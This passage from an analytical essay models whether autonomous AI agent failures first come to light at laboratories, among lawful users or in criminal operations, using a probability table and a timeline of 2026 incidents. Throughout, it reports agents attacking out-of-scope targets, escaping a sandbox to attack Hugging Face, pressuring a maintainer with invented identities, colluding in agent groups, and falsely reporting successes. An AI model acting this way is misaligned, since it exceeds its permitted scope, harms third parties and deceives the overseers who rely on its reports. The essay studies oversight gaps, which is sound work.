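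Criminals' agents may have fewer autonomous failures per run, even though criminals supervise them less. An ARTEX agent that fails against one target can often move on to another, while an agent with one impossible task and a large budget can only give up or break the rules. Criminals' agents also have fewer rules to break.

Criminals may still lack a protection that ordinary customers have. In early experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack targets outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. Criminals who connect a model to their own framework would lose much of that protection.

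### How many failures people see

Whether a failure becomes known depends on more than supervision. A simple model multiplies four quantities:

**failures seen = runs × chance of deviation × chance of no correction × chance of recognition**

A deviation is an autonomous failure that somebody may still correct. Recognition means that somebody identifies it publicly as the agent's own doing. With invented figures for one laboratory and for criminals as a group, the model gives:

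| | Laboratory | Criminals |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of deviation | 1% | 0.1% |
| Deviations | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of no correction | 50% | 95% |
| Uncorrected failures | 50 | 95 |
| Chance of recognition | 90% | 10% |
| Failures seen | 45 | 9.5 |

Both settings start with 100 deviations. The criminals end up with almost twice as many uncorrected failures as the laboratory, but the public sees nearly five times as many failures from the laboratory as from the criminals. The public would see equal numbers from both if people recognised about 47% of the criminals' failures.

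If failures occur independently and at a steady rate, and both settings start on the same day, the same figures give a 66% chance (95 out of 145) that the first uncorrected failure will be a criminal's. But there is an 83% chance (45 out of 54.5) that the first failure anybody sees will be the laboratory's. So even if premise 5 were right about where failures occur, the first public case would probably come from a laboratory.

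Laboratories also start earlier, because they have each new model before anyone else. If the table covers a year and the laboratory starts four months before the criminals, the laboratory will have had about 17 uncorrected failures by the time they begin. The laboratory is therefore likely to come first in both senses for any failure that needs a very strong model.

These results depend heavily on the invented chance of deviation, and the real figure varies enormously. Nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5 went out of bounds, compared with six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first searched. The first rate is nearly 5,000 times the second. They aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations, but the gap shows that a single rate is of little use for describing AI agents in general.

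One agent's failure can also make other agents more likely to fail. At OpenAI, over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack once it was under way. One agent's discovery made hundreds of others more likely to deviate, but the result appears in the public record as a single incident. The same could happen on ARTEX, whose agents record their findings in a shared database.

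One laboratory's disclosure can also lead others to recognise their own failures. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found its own cases within a day. AISI has gone back through about 40,000 old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A laboratory may have little chance of recognising a failure in the week it happens but a high chance a few months later, because it can reread its records once it knows what to look for, which a criminal's victim usually can't do.

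### Which failures to expect first

Laboratories will probably be the first to see overreach by the strongest models, especially on tasks that the agent can't complete by permitted means. They have those models first and give them the most demanding work, and their written limits make violations easier to recognize.

Everyday failures, such as deleted files or unwanted messages, should appear first among lawful users. These users run a huge number of agents, and the person harmed is often the user or somebody who knows where to complain. If they had 10 million runs, each with a 0.01% chance of deviation, and half of the deviations were corrected and half of the rest were recognized, people would see 250 failures, far more than in either column of the table.

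Criminals' agents will probably fail mostly in ways that require neither a strong model nor clear limits on what the agent may do, such as falsely reporting success. If an agent causes damage that the criminal didn't order, victims will usually assume it was part of the crime.

Failures that take a long time to develop are different, because criminals are much less likely to correct them. Suppose the table's chances of no correction applied to each day separately. A laboratory's failing agent would then have about a 0.1% chance of running uncorrected for ten days, and a criminal's about 60%. Out of 100 deviations in each setting, people would recognize about six of the criminals' long failures and almost certainly none of the laboratory's, even though any given failure is much less likely to be recognized in a criminal operation. So if agents start to run for weeks after their operators lose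 interest, criminal operations are a likely place to find the first case.

But OpenAI's agents misused the package store from May to July, with one interruption. OpenAI's real chance of correcting the misuse on any given day must have been far below 50%, so laboratories may have less of an advantage over criminals than the example implies.

OpenAI expects criminals to deliberately build and use groups of cooperating agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face. That would be misuse, but such groups could also fail in a new way. OpenAI's agents took assignments from one another and sometimes sacrificed their own tasks to help the group. A criminal's agents might do the same and drift from what the criminal wanted, and a criminal who only asked about results would be slow to notice.

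### The order of the 2026 cases

| When it happened | What happened | Setting | When people recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | An agent published an attack on a Matplotlib maintainer, probably on its own | Lawful hobbyist | February |
| By March | Office agents hacked a simulated company | Irregular's experiments | March |
| From April | Claude models broke into real organisations | Tests for Anthropic | 24 July |
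| May to July | OpenAI's agents left their sandbox, and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July | Tests at OpenAI | 20 July |
| 25 to 28 July | An agent used invented identities to press a software maintainer | Tests at AISI | 28 July |
| Autumn | ARTEX agents reported thefts that had not happened | Criminal operation | November |

Autonomous failures appeared last among criminals, judging by either when the failures happened or when they were recognized. The only possible earlier criminal case is July's JadePuffer ransomware attack, which was a failure only if the attacker meant to return the data. Lawful users also have older cases, such as the Replit deletion of July 2025.

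This order contradicts premise 5 if "appear" means "come to light". It is much weaker evidence of where failures first occur, because the model predicts that criminal cases will be missing from the record when outsiders recognise few of them.

A defender of premise 5 could reply that these laboratory tests were among the least supervised settings, and there is much truth in this. Anthropic admits that its monitoring of its own agents had missed evaluations, most of which it checked only by reviewing a sample of transcripts afterwards. At OpenAI, agents ran for days with nobody reading along. But this reply undermines premise 4, because it places laboratories alongside criminals among those who correct their agents least.

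Weak correction alone can't explain the pattern either. Anthropic's tests went uncorrected for months but produced only a handful of known incidents in 141,006 runs. AISI caught its agents within three days, but by then they had gone out of bounds in 10 of 122 runs.
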